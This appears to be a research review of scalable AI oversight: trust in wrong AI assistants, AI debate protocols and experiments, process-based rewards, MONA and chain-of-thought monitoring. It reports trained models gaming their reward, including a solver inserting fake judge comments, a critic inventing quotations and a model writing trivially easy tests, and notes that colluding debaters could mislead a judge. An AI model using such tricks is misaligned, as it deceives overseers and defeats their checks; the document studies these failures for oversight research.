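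In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer to each. For some students, the first four answers were all wrong, and they learned this after each conversation. They still adopted the assistant's fifth answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% among students whose assistant had been right four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched anyway, because the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about.

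When students didn't learn the right answers, the assistant's accuracy made no clear difference to how often they sided with it. Across the experiments, people without this feedback sided with an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and with an always-right one 38% of the time. Seeing results protected people, and of the two insulated judges, only the outcome-only judge sees them. Arguing for true answers gave the assistant an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own.

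Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied opinions instead of test answers in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against, so it was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them.

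In another experiment, the AI was told to use only accurate claims. It then raised belief in the conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points, but still lowered it by 11.0. This suggests that listening is safer if the AI is honest, but not completely safe. About 91% of the theories were false, and the AI still made people somewhat more inclined to believe them, although only 5.9% of its claims were clearly false. The AI in Geanakoplos's example, which lists only what is right with each program, could mislead people in the same way. The danger also depends on what a model will argue for, since the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the conspiracy theories.

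### When an explanation helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people judged an AI's answers more accurately when they also saw its explanations. They gave people verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI's answer that was right 60% of the time. Among people who saw only the answer, 62.5% of judgments were correct when the AI was right, and 27.5% were correct when it was wrong. With the AI's explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, which was higher than the AI's own 60%.

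The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, people solved 37.0% of the puzzles on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Also reading or viewing an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

One possible reason is that a reader can check an explanation of a logic question against the passage and notice where it goes wrong. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the reader has to translate back into shapes. Cai and colleagues' judges also had to compare words with pictures. In Marusich and colleagues' study, checking could not have shown which answer was right, because a few facts about a student don't determine whether the student passed.

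Palod and colleagues' results fit this pattern loosely. Among people who thought they could solve a problem with more time, those who saw the one-sided explanation judged 61.0% of answers correctly, while those who saw only the answer judged 47.4% correctly. The difference was smaller among people who couldn't solve the problem at all, and people who already knew the answer did slightly better without the explanation. An explanation may help most when the judge can check it but wouldn't have thought of it.

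This is a guess made after the results were known. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, and they used a newer model for the logic questions than for the puzzles. Explanations written by experts also helped less than the AI's, raising accuracy to 55.5%, and ease of checking doesn't obviously explain that. People also might not have checked even when they could. *Show me the evidence* (2026) mentions studies in which explanations with links to sources reduced mistaken reliance on AI, although few people looked at the evidence in those sources.

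Changing the explanation's content may also help. Palod and colleagues gave another group an explanation in which the AI argued both for and against its answer. Compared with people who saw only the answer, this group accepted more of the right answers (67.7% versus 60.4%) and fewer of the wrong ones (46.9% versus 54.2%). With 25 people in the group, both differences are uncertain, but no other kind of explanation in the study produced a clear improvement on both measures.

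## Hearing an opponent as well: debate

In Palod and colleagues' study, a single AI wrote the arguments for and against its own answer, and nothing rewarded it for arguing well against that answer. In debate, a second AI argues against the answer and is rewarded for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

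### The rules

Two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each debater to win as often as it can. Neither has to lie, since both may give the same answer. After training, users can take a model's answer without any debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the objection would have picked Alaska for a bad reason, so the debate should go on until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because switching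 concedes that Alaska was not the best answer. This rule keeps the debate short, since the debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about vacations.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the hospital's AI tells the judge that its program handles every recorded weight correctly. A critic answers that the old clinic's records are in pounds. If the AI denies this, the critic can point to the child listed at 44, and someone can weigh the child. Each new lie has to be about a narrower fact that is easier to check, and the critic needs to expose only one of the lies.

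Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test and list ways it could fail. A judge may already believe the lie and reject premises that both debaters accept. Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence, so refuting one proves little. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

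### What a judge could decide in principle

Irving and colleagues compare debate with some standard classes of problems in computer science. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They ask which questions H can settle with different kinds of help. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

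| What the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) | P |
| One proof, with no opponent | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| One statement and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A debate that may be longer for longer questions | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

For example, a single factor proves that a number isn't prime. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists generally believe it is much larger than NP.

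Counting primes shows what the opponent adds. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose a debater claims 26. The judge asks how many are in each half. The debater's two counts must add up to 26, but the true counts are 15 up to 50 and 10 above it, so at least one of the debater's counts is false. The opponent points out a false one, and the debater splits that half again. After at most seven splits, they disagree about a single number, perhaps 91, and the judge checks that it is 7 × 13 and therefore not prime. Nobody could list all the primes up to 100 digits long, but a debate about how many there are would need only about 333 splits.

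The comparison assumes a judge that never makes a mistake on the final check, but Cai and colleagues' judges made many mistakes. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The opponent in the prime-counting debate must know which half contains the false count, and Irving and colleagues don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the programs chose the six. Part of this gain came from the classifier only having to choose between the two digits the programs had named. When it considered all ten digits, and the dishonest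 program didn't have to commit to one, it was right 74.4% of the time, which is a fairer comparison with 59.4% and still favors debate. However, neither program could lie about a pixel's color.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can win even when its opponent knows the debater is wrong. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and it came up in practice debates between people.

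The usual example is a number with several hundred digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them would take an enormous computation. Suppose the judge doesn't know the test. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent can run the test, so it knows one of the ten claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to say which one. If it guesses, it has a one in ten chance of being right, and its chance of guessing right in three successive rounds of splitting is one in a thousand. The judge sees the debater answer every challenge while the opponent can't find a mistake.

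The judge can't side with an opponent just for insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument. The same problem can arise with large programs, where two AIs might both be fairly sure that 10,000 lines of code will fail on some input, but neither can identify the faulty line.

One response is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) takes this approach and proves that the side with the correct answer can then expect to do better, even if its running time is limited. But the written argument may be very long. For software, the documentation would have to explain every part of the code and answer every plausible objection in advance.

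### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, still splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find the false one.

The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They split that claim in turn, and so on until a person can check what is left. In a simplified form, the prover's payoff from a bet is

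w · s · (z − p),

where p is the estimator's probability, z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, s is +1 for a bet that p is too low and −1 for a bet that it is too high, and w is the size of the stake. Only the last bet uses a person's verdict for z. In the earlier rounds, the protocol checks whether the estimator's probability for a claim agrees with the ones it gives to the parts of that claim.

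In the example of the large number, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but that it doesn't know which. It then gives a probability of 90% to each claim of the form "there is no factor in this range" and a probability of 0 to "the number is prime". If the prover picks a range and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can gain on average only if it has information about where the factor is. Splitting the claim into pieces that nobody can assess therefore no longer helps the prover.

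If the number is prime and the estimator dishonestly gives the same probabilities, the same bet wins 0.1 every time. The stakes grow each round, so an honest prover's later gains outweigh any earlier losses.

This works well only for arguments that survive small doubts about their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose that 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works. To reduce that majority to a tie, the estimator would have to cast doubt on five of the 20, or reduce the credibility of each of the 20 by a quarter, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all hold is more fragile. Its ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each step is enough to defeat it.

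The difference matters because an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With three rounds, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the ten-step proof. The estimator's errors must be smaller than this payoff, and the paper's bound on its computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. By that bound, the ten-step proof needs about 1,500 times as much computation as the drug studies, before accounting for its larger number of parts. Each additional part in a split multiplies the bound by more than eight, so the prover has to split its claims into only a few parts at a time.

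The protocol rejects a true claim when it has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false rejections because an honest estimator can't tell a fragile true argument from a fragile false one. They also assume that the honest prover knows the answer to every smaller claim. The result is a delicate theorem about idealized players. In July 2026 they published a corrected version, after three of them found that the original definition of stability had led to an error in the main result.

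### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Most early experiments used questions about long texts. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of debate didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge but not from the debaters. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues add that many judges in those consultancies went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters and a hidden text. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of it must have come from debaters showing the judge the right passage, which the judge couldn't otherwise see. For a judge who has the text, being shown the passage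 only shortens the search. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate without hiding anything, it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the questions unaided.

### Training against a judge who hears a critic

Those experiments mostly used debate to help a judge with one decision at a time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's August 2026 experiment used it to train a model, which gave the model thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to competition math problems and also played the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself and didn't learn during the experiment. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

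| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who read the solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who read the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but the models differed more after their peaks, when accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its best level with one. This is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

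Without a critic, the model learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or from another reviewer. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks didn't appear when a critic attacked the solutions.

The critic also learned tricks. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed, and they had to limit critiques to 150 words. Even then, the critic used capital letters and announced catastrophic errors. In some runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because objecting earned it more reward. But a length limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

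The tricks got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped with this weaker judge but made no difference with the stronger one. With the weaker judge, the solver also began to use capital letters too.

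Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible, regardless of the truth. They are not very concerned if the critic lies, because users get only the solver. That is a reasonable defense of debate as a training method, since the solver did improve. It would be less reassuring to a pharmacist who had to read the debate to decide whether to trust a program.

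In a further test, they rewarded the critic for correct verdicts. It learned to judge solutions accurately itself, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the right verdict. So even a critic that could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones had trouble getting this judge to agree, which is some evidence against the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The task may have made persuasion harder, because the judge had to rule only on the final answer, and a gap in the reasoning doesn't show that the answer is wrong. To be certain that it is wrong, the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

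The researchers also note that both AIs must be trying to win. If they already shared a goal that conflicted with the judge's, they could cooperate to mislead the judge. A result from mathematics may not carry over to subjects where no critic can point to a definite error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, with easier problems and different models, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

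The answer key had a drawback too. Models trained with it earned clearly higher rewards on practice problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller for models trained with a judge, and the researchers don't yet know why.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues (May 2026) compared a judge that saw only the proposed answer with judges that heard more. They used 976 programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles, and five pairs of models, with the stronger model in each pair as debater and the weaker one as judge. The debaters had not been trained to win debates.

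They scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects with the share of the judge's rejections that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for right answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly even if most answers are right.

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairs, judges' acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected about as many right answers as they did under consultancy. The critic made these judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas an unopposed explanation had mostly made Cai and colleagues' judges more lenient.

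The successful pairs differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was when it saw the answer alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarized what each side had said. The pattern is plausible but tentative, because there were only five pairs. Both features were missing in the same two pairs, so these results can't show which mattered more.

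For one successful pair, the researchers also varied the judge. They used a smaller and a larger model, and gave the judge either long instructions to be skeptical and work through an example or simpler instructions.

| Judge and instructions | Answer only | With the AI's own case | With the critic's first objection | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, skeptical | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
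| Smaller judge, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Larger judge, skeptical | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Larger judge, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

Scores with a critic hardly vary between judges, while the insulated judge's score depends a great deal on how good the judge is. The critic's first objection raises the score by 18.5 points for the smaller judge with skeptical instructions, 10.1 points for the same judge with simpler ones, and about 5 points for the larger judge. The long instructions seem to have encouraged the smaller judge to invent counterexamples to correct programs. A developer who wants to measure how much insulation lowers scores should therefore try improving the insulated judge first, because comparing debate with a badly instructed judge exaggerates the benefit of debate.

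Once the judge had seen the critic's first objection, further speeches from both sides didn't change the score in any of the three successful pairs. Replacing the critic with a second AI that defended its own answer didn't help either, at least on the programming problems. A developer who wants a verdict on one piece of work probably needs only a single critique.

In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within about three points of the critic's, so the judge was in effect adopting the critic's opinion. That is fine as long as the critic is honest. These critics were free to agree with the answer and had no training that rewarded objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's critic also conceded often at first, but stopped once training rewarded it for winning. Elasky and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about asking an untrained model for a second opinion than about hearing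 a debater that has learned to win.

### People who hear a debate

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 Americans judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks filter particles less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of those views. Participants gave a verdict, questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing a randomly chosen side, and then gave a second verdict.

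Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among skeptics, though the difference among skeptics could be due to chance.

The consultancy results show why an unopposed adviser didn't help. Advisers arguing for the right answer persuaded 75% of the people who had started out wrong, while those arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the people who had started out right. True claims were therefore easier to argue for. But people were right more often than not to begin with, so the adviser was wrong in 140 of the 223 sessions where the two disagreed. Across all 223, about 71 people lost a right answer and 62 gained one. In a debate, the person always hears someone defend the right answer.

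The debaters also had scientific sources that the participants hadn't seen. As in the experiments with hidden texts, some of the gain probably came from the facts the debaters quoted rather than from the debate itself.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (life built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy was 51.3% before consultancy and 48.8% after.

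The two groups started ten points apart, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. After hearing the arguments, the debate group was 8.8 points ahead. With about a hundred people in each condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The rise within the debate group is better evidence, though a group that starts below 50% on a two-option question has more room to improve.

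Carro and colleagues also took a vote among people who had read the same debate, counting confident people more heavily, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among people who said they were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of people overall.

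AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of the larger models were right close to or above 90% of the time before the debate, so they had little room to improve. This doesn't explain the results for the small models, none of which clearly improved. Rahman and colleagues had found better results with AI judges that played particular people, each with a given age, politics and view of COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate.

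When Carro and colleagues let three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they were judging, the one that disagreed with the other two gave in more often when it was right (25.8%) than when it was wrong (17.7%). In panels of different models, the dissenting judge gave in more often when it was wrong. That reversal could be chance with three judges, but it was clear with seven. A developer who wants several AI judges should probably use different models and count their votes before they talk.

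### Rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether style can win a debate. Two AIs argued about who committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story, which the judges hadn't read. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, add logical fallacies, or create an early impression that would influence how the judges took the rest.

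In a study of 369 people who each judged one debate, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Each device seemed to shift verdicts by 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to confirm any single device's effect. The devices helped a side whether its position was true or false.

For comparison, debate improved accuracy by 6.9 points in Rahman and colleagues' study, so clever wording on the wrong side could plausibly cancel a gain of that size. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, for two reasons. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which selected for rhetorical devices that work. They also rewrote only one side. If both AIs had learned to persuade, their devices might partly offset each other, although the honest side might not be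 as good at using them.

Speaking order may matter even more. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same order in every version, so the culprit may just have been more obvious in the two where the truthful side went first. Overall, people were right only about half the time, so the truthful side had hardly any advantage. This may be because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often blamed.

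Some people resisted the devices. The 88 who could say afterwards which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Asking judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help, but careful readers may just be more likely both to focus on it and to be right. Nobody has tested whether asking helps.

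### What the experiments compared

Few of these studies included a judge who heard no arguments, and they didn't all mean the same thing by it.

| Study | Did it measure a judge who heard no argument? |
|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Partly. The classifier also judged from random pixels. |
| Brown-Cohen and Kenton | No. Even without a critic, the judge read the written solution. |
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes. The judge saw the problem and the answer alone. |
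| Rahman and colleagues | Partly. People gave a verdict beforehand, from what they already believed. |
| Carro and colleagues | Partly, in the same way. |
| Liu and colleagues | No. Everyone read a debate. |

In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiment, the judge ruled on the solver's final answer, and the written solution was the solver's argument for that answer. The solver used the solution to impersonate the judge. Their baseline is therefore closer to consultancy than to an insulated judge, and the experiment can't show whether a judge who saw only the final number would have been harder to fool. Such a judge would have had to solve each problem alone, which it could do about two-thirds of the time.

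None of the six compares debate with outcome-only judging. The runs with an answer key come closest, and they produced the best solver. But an answer key is complete, immediate and always right, unlike the hospital's incident log. Those runs show how well a model can learn from perfect results, but they give little evidence about learning from results that are late or incomplete.

A fair test would use work like the dosing program, with one judge who waits for results and another who hears a debate on the first day. If a flaw harms one patient in 5,000, there is a 45% chance that it will harm at least one of the 3,000 patients treated in the first three months, and the first judge will learn of it only if somebody recognizes the overdose. For debate to do better, the critic would have to find such flaws and convince the judge that they were real more than 45% of the time. To find the flaw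 in the dosing program, the critic would also need to see the old clinic's records.

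## Checking the steps: process-based oversight

A debate about the dosing program can't begin until the program is finished. The hospital could instead check each decision as the AI makes it, including the decision to treat every weight as kilograms. A pharmacist who had to approve that decision separately would have a good chance of remembering the old clinic.

In a 2022 essay for Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for two reasons that developers should build AI systems whose steps can be checked. First, a judge can approve the steps of a task even when nobody will see the outcome in time, such as predicting a vaccine's effects over decades. Second, a system can't game an outcome measure if it is never scored on outcomes.

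### Testing the two premises

Process-based oversight requires a developer to break a long task into short steps that make sense separately. Ought gives the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, and checks whether each one had subjects similar to this person, was a randomized trial, and has glaring faults. It discards the studies that fail and summarizes the rest. If none are left, it broadens the question and starts again. A judge can check any of these steps fairly quickly, but the person might take iron for years without learning whether it helped.

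People learn which processes to trust partly from the outcomes of earlier or smaller tasks, so judging by process still relies on outcomes. People trust randomized trials partly because weaker kinds of study have so often been wrong. Engineers trusted the parts of the Webb telescope partly because they had tested them on the ground. Where nobody has such experience, a careful judge might approve every step of a mistaken argument, as physicists did for decades with the ether.

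The second premise is true but incomplete. A system that isn't rewarded for good camera footage has no reason to tamper with the camera. But it is rewarded for the judge's approval, so it could learn to propose steps that merely look sensible. Small steps are easier to check than a finished program, but an AI that submits thousands of them has many chances to discover what the judge overlooks.

Developers may also find it hard to avoid training on outcomes. Ought admits that training a whole system at once can almost always improve any single measure of its results. Suppose a search engine has one part that estimates an author's expertise and another that estimates how trustworthy a page is. If the company adjusts both parts together to raise users' ratings, the ratings will probably go up, but the first part may no longer estimate expertise. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based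 system would reject such changes to itself. A commenter on Ought's essay asked why the system's owners would build in that rule when they were under strong pressure to improve the results.

### Is a process easier to check than an outcome?

Another reader of the essay doubted that complicated processes are easier to make safe. People who know which outcome a machine-learning system was trained to achieve, and in what environment, can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of handwritten lines. They can also generate difficult test inputs for the trained system automatically. On this view, people should perhaps use their limited time to specify the outcome better.

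The dosing program supports this objection. One part of it reads the number in the weight field, and another multiplies a weight in kilograms by a dose per kilogram. Each part works correctly, but the connection between them is flawed. A judge who approves parts one at a time can miss such a flaw, and a program with 30 parts has 435 pairs that might not fit together. Checking against a well-specified outcome, such as the right dose for the child's actual weight, would expose the error as soon as someone weighed the child.

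However, the objection assumes that people can measure the outcome once they have specified it. A government that carefully defines a good pension reform still can't observe today how the reform will turn out in 2060. Knowing what a system was trained to achieve also helps less when the system can satisfy the measure without meeting the goal. People who know that the AI in the vault was trained on camera footage can predict that the footage will look good, but not that the diamond will be there. The objection is strong for work with quick and trustworthy results, but Ought's first reason concerns other kinds of work.

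### How step-by-step rewards work

To train a model on its steps, a developer first needs someone to mark them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people read solutions to competition math problems line by line. The readers marked each step as good, bad or neutral and stopped at the first mistake, producing about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then trained a model to predict the marks so it could score new solutions without human help. Such a model is called a process reward model, while an outcome reward model learns only from whether final answers were right.

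To give a whole solution one score, a developer has to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct, a ten-step solution scores 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.82, and a twenty-step solution scores about 0.67. Multiplying therefore penalizes long solutions. Giving a point for every correct step would be worse, since a model could raise its score by padding its solutions with trivial steps. A developer can also use the lowest step score, on the principle that one bad step ruins a proof.

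Step scores can also make training more precise. Suppose a solution goes wrong at step seven of ten. A reward based only on the final answer would be zero, which discourages the six good steps along with the bad one. Rewarding each step can encourage the first six and discourage only the seventh.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers alone with feedback on reasoning steps, using grade-school word problems. Feedback on final answers produced about as many right answers and needed fewer human labels. But getting sound steps required either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Compared with the previous best results, their best methods reduced wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7% and faulty reasoning among solutions with right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

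Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision also led to more correct answers on harder problems. They had each reward model pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time and the outcome reward model 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but a smaller experiment that controlled for this also favored step labels. The researchers used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model had no chance to learn which errors the scorer would miss.

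### Why final answers came to dominate

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on its reasoning model R1. One version, R1-Zero, learned mainly from automatic checks of its final answers, and its score on a math competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The report listed process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning, among the methods that hadn't worked. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. People couldn't label enough steps, and automatic labels weren't good enough. Process reward models also encouraged reward hacking and had to be retrained as the main model changed.

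Grading against an answer key avoids all of these problems. It is cheap, and neither fatigue nor a model's arguments can affect the result. It also leaves the model free to find methods that no human labeler would think of. Other developers adopted similar rewards during 2025, mostly for mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check.

In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang and colleagues used the answer key to label individual steps. They had a model finish a solution several times from a given step, and scored the step by how often the finished solutions reached the right answer. With eight attempts from each of ten steps, labeling one solution takes 80 completions. The label measures whether a step tends to lead to a right answer, not whether it is valid, so a nonsensical step can get a full score if the model has memorized the answer.

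Rewards for reasoning are still useful where an answer key is missing or insufficient. Mang and colleagues used them to make miracle steps rarer. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained one model to grade whole proofs and rewarded another for proofs that got good grades. It also trained the grader to report only real faults. Step scores can also help a developer choose among several finished solutions, as in Lightman and colleagues' experiment.

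### Approval without hindsight

MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, keeps the judge's approval of each step but doesn't need a list of correct steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. If r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, the training signal for the action at that step is

r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> + …,

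where γ is a number up to 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. MONA replaces this with

r<sub>t</sub> + a<sub>t</sub>,

where a<sub>t</sub> is the overseer's judgment, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be later. The AI can still make long-term plans, but only in ways that the overseer can recognize as sensible.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training rewarded the model if the program passed its own tests. The model learned to write tests that were too easy. Its reward rose, but its programs did worse on hidden tests that checked whether they solved the problem.

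An invented example shows how MONA changes this. Suppose the model's programs pass demanding tests 40% of the time and trivial ones every time. Ordinary training gives an average reward of 0.4 for writing demanding tests and 1 for writing trivial ones. Under MONA, another language model scores the tests on how well they fit the problem. If the demanding tests score 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.2, the model being trained learns to write demanding tests. It still gets a reward when its program passes, but that reward affects only how it learns to write programs.

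In the experiment, MONA prevented the two-step trick. The MONA-trained model passed its own tests less often than the ordinarily trained model but did better on the hidden tests, so it lost performance only on the measure that the other model had been gaming.

The loss can be more serious when the overseer has poor foresight. Ought's example of a system trained on outcomes is MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without training on human games. An overseer who approved each move on its apparent merits could have kept such a system from learning moves whose value no human could see. MONA also doesn't stop a trick that fits into a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected outputs of its tests. MONA's protection would disappear if the overseer began to approve whatever kinds of tests had led to high scores, because the results would then affect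 the reward.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model trained on its final answers usually still writes out its reasoning. A reader can use that text to check how the model reached a result, even if nobody approved the steps. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measured how much this helps by comparing three kinds of judge. One saw only the model's actions, meaning its tool calls, what the tools returned, and its final answer. Another saw only the chain of thought, and the third saw everything.

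The judges answered questions about what the model had done, in three kinds of test:

- In the first, the researchers changed something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and asked whether it had influenced the answer.
- In the second, they used problems that have only a few known solutions. One asks how fast a particle called a muon must be moving to travel 1,000 meters before it decays, which requires one of a few results from relativity. The judge had to find signs that the model had used one of them.
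- In the third, they used tasks where they could establish misbehavior independently. If a model passes the tests of an impossible programming task, for example, it must have cheated.

The score is the share of real cases the judge detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases the judge clears. A judge who detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One who flips a coin scores 0.25, and one who accuses every model scores zero.

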